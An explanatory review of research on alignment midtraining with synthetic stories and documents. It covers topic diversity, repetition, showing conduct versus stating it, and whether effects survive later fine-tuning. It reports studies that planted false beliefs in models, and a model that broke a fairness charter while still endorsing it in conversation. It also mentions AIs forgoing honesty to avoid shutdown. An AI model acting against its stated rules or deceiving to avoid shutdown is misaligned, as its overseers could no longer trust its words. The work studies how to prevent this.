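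An earlier study of general training text, *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, also found a benefit from variety. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write about them. They then trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on a mixture of these texts and 34 billion tokens of real text.

One experiment compared sets of texts that differed in the number of topics and the number of texts about each. Each set accounted for 4.5 billion tokens of training, so the smaller sets were repeated several times.

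| Topics | 10 texts per topic | 20 texts per topic | 30 texts per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 million texts, read 7.8 times | 2 million texts, read 4.5 times | 3 million texts, read 3.0 times |
| 300,000 | 3 million texts, read 2.6 times | 6 million texts, read 1.5 times | 9 million texts, read once |

The fairest comparison is between the two sets of 3 million texts, because both were repeated about equally often in training. Across the experiment, models trained on more topics generally scored better on tests of common sense and basic science. More texts per topic helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off or reversed. By analogy, a model might learn more from 300 temptations with ten stories each than from 100 temptations with 30 stories each.

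Chen and colleagues measured variety by repeatedly giving a language model ten random texts and asking it to sort them into groups. Their score is

D = (1/N) × Σ C(i)/S(i)

where C(i) is the number of groups in round i, S(i) is the average number of texts per group, and N is the number of rounds. Ten unrelated texts score 10, five pairs score 2.5, and ten texts of one kind score 0.1. Models trained on higher-scoring sets usually performed better, while compression ratio and counts of repeated words gave inconsistent results. In their method, the language model chose the criteria for grouping. A story project could instead tell it to group stories by the AI's temptation and reason.

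They also compared ways of seeding the prompts. Combining a topic, a style such as a blog post, and a persona for the intended reader gave the best results. GPT-4o picked the most suitable persona from a random selection. Letting it also pick and combine several topics made the texts less varied, possibly because it kept choosing the same combinations. This is a reason to let a program draw the seeds instead. The sets differed somewhat in size, and the tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so the study can't show that personas improve a model's conduct.

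Other comparisons changed more than variety. Kutasov and colleagues varied the system prompts and added tool descriptions in reinforcement learning, while keeping the users' requests the same. Behaviour on their tests improved by a small but significant amount. But those tests also involve tools, so the improvement may have come from making the training more like the tests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares synthetic documents with instruction-style examples, which the researchers varied by inserting animals chosen at random from a list. It treats the result as a comparison of whole training methods.

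### How much repetition is harmful?

A model can learn some lessons well from a small set of texts. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false claims using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, repeating each one 20 times as often to keep the amount of training the same. This made no difference for the more plausible claims. For one very implausible claim, the share of answers that agreed with it fell from 80% to 50%.

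For stories about AIs, the effect of repetition may depend on what the model already predicts an AI will do. A model may easily learn that an AI gives accurate opening hours. It may need more varied stories to learn that an AI would stay honest when honesty leads to its shutdown, because so much fiction suggests otherwise. If so, a project should use its widest range of stories for the hardest decisions.

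Too much repetition can also hurt. Chen and colleagues varied how many times a model trained on the same 12.9 billion tokens of synthetic text. Accuracy generally improved up to about one and a half passes and dropped sharply after about two and a half. The share of real text fell as repetition increased, so repetition may be only part of the cause.

### Showing conduct and stating it

Bare statements of good conduct don't seem to be the most effective option, even though they are the densest. Slocum and colleagues found that documents such as news articles worked better than plain explanations of the same false fact with the same number of tokens. Making weak documents more consistent and more direct about the fact also helped, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

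Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar advantage for examples of conduct. They invented a world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, and a charter with seven rules for assigning them fairly. They midtrained models on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only five of the rules.

The documents helped the models follow the other two rules. The largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. A model with 27 billion parameters improved from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the documents showing an AI following these two rules with the same number of tokens describing such behaviour in general terms.

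Together, these results weaken the case for slogans and support using texts that show a character making a specific choice and make clear what it did. A story can do that in about a thousand words if it begins shortly before the decision and leaves out most of the scenery. With a fixed number of tokens, a project could write nine or ten such stories in place of each XXF story, each with a different temptation. This would increase both density and variety, though nobody appears to have tried it with the XXF template.

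### Does the effect survive later training?

A good collection of stories may matter less than the training that follows it. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter, that figure fell to 13%, even though the model had already been trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents and related material.

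Adding more documents did not solve this problem. In several models, varying the amount of midtraining text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens affected behaviour less than small changes to the fine-tuning examples did. The model that chose the cheapest crews still described the charter correctly in conversation and endorsed it about as often as before.

Findings differ on how long such effects last in realistic training. Baines and colleagues report that in OpenAI's study with the documents by Tice and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason. The documents also did not clearly improve its behaviour in more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model less harmful, so it reinforced the documents' lesson. A model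 that later learns to maximise profit or finish tasks by any means may need more than a varied set of stories to stay honest.
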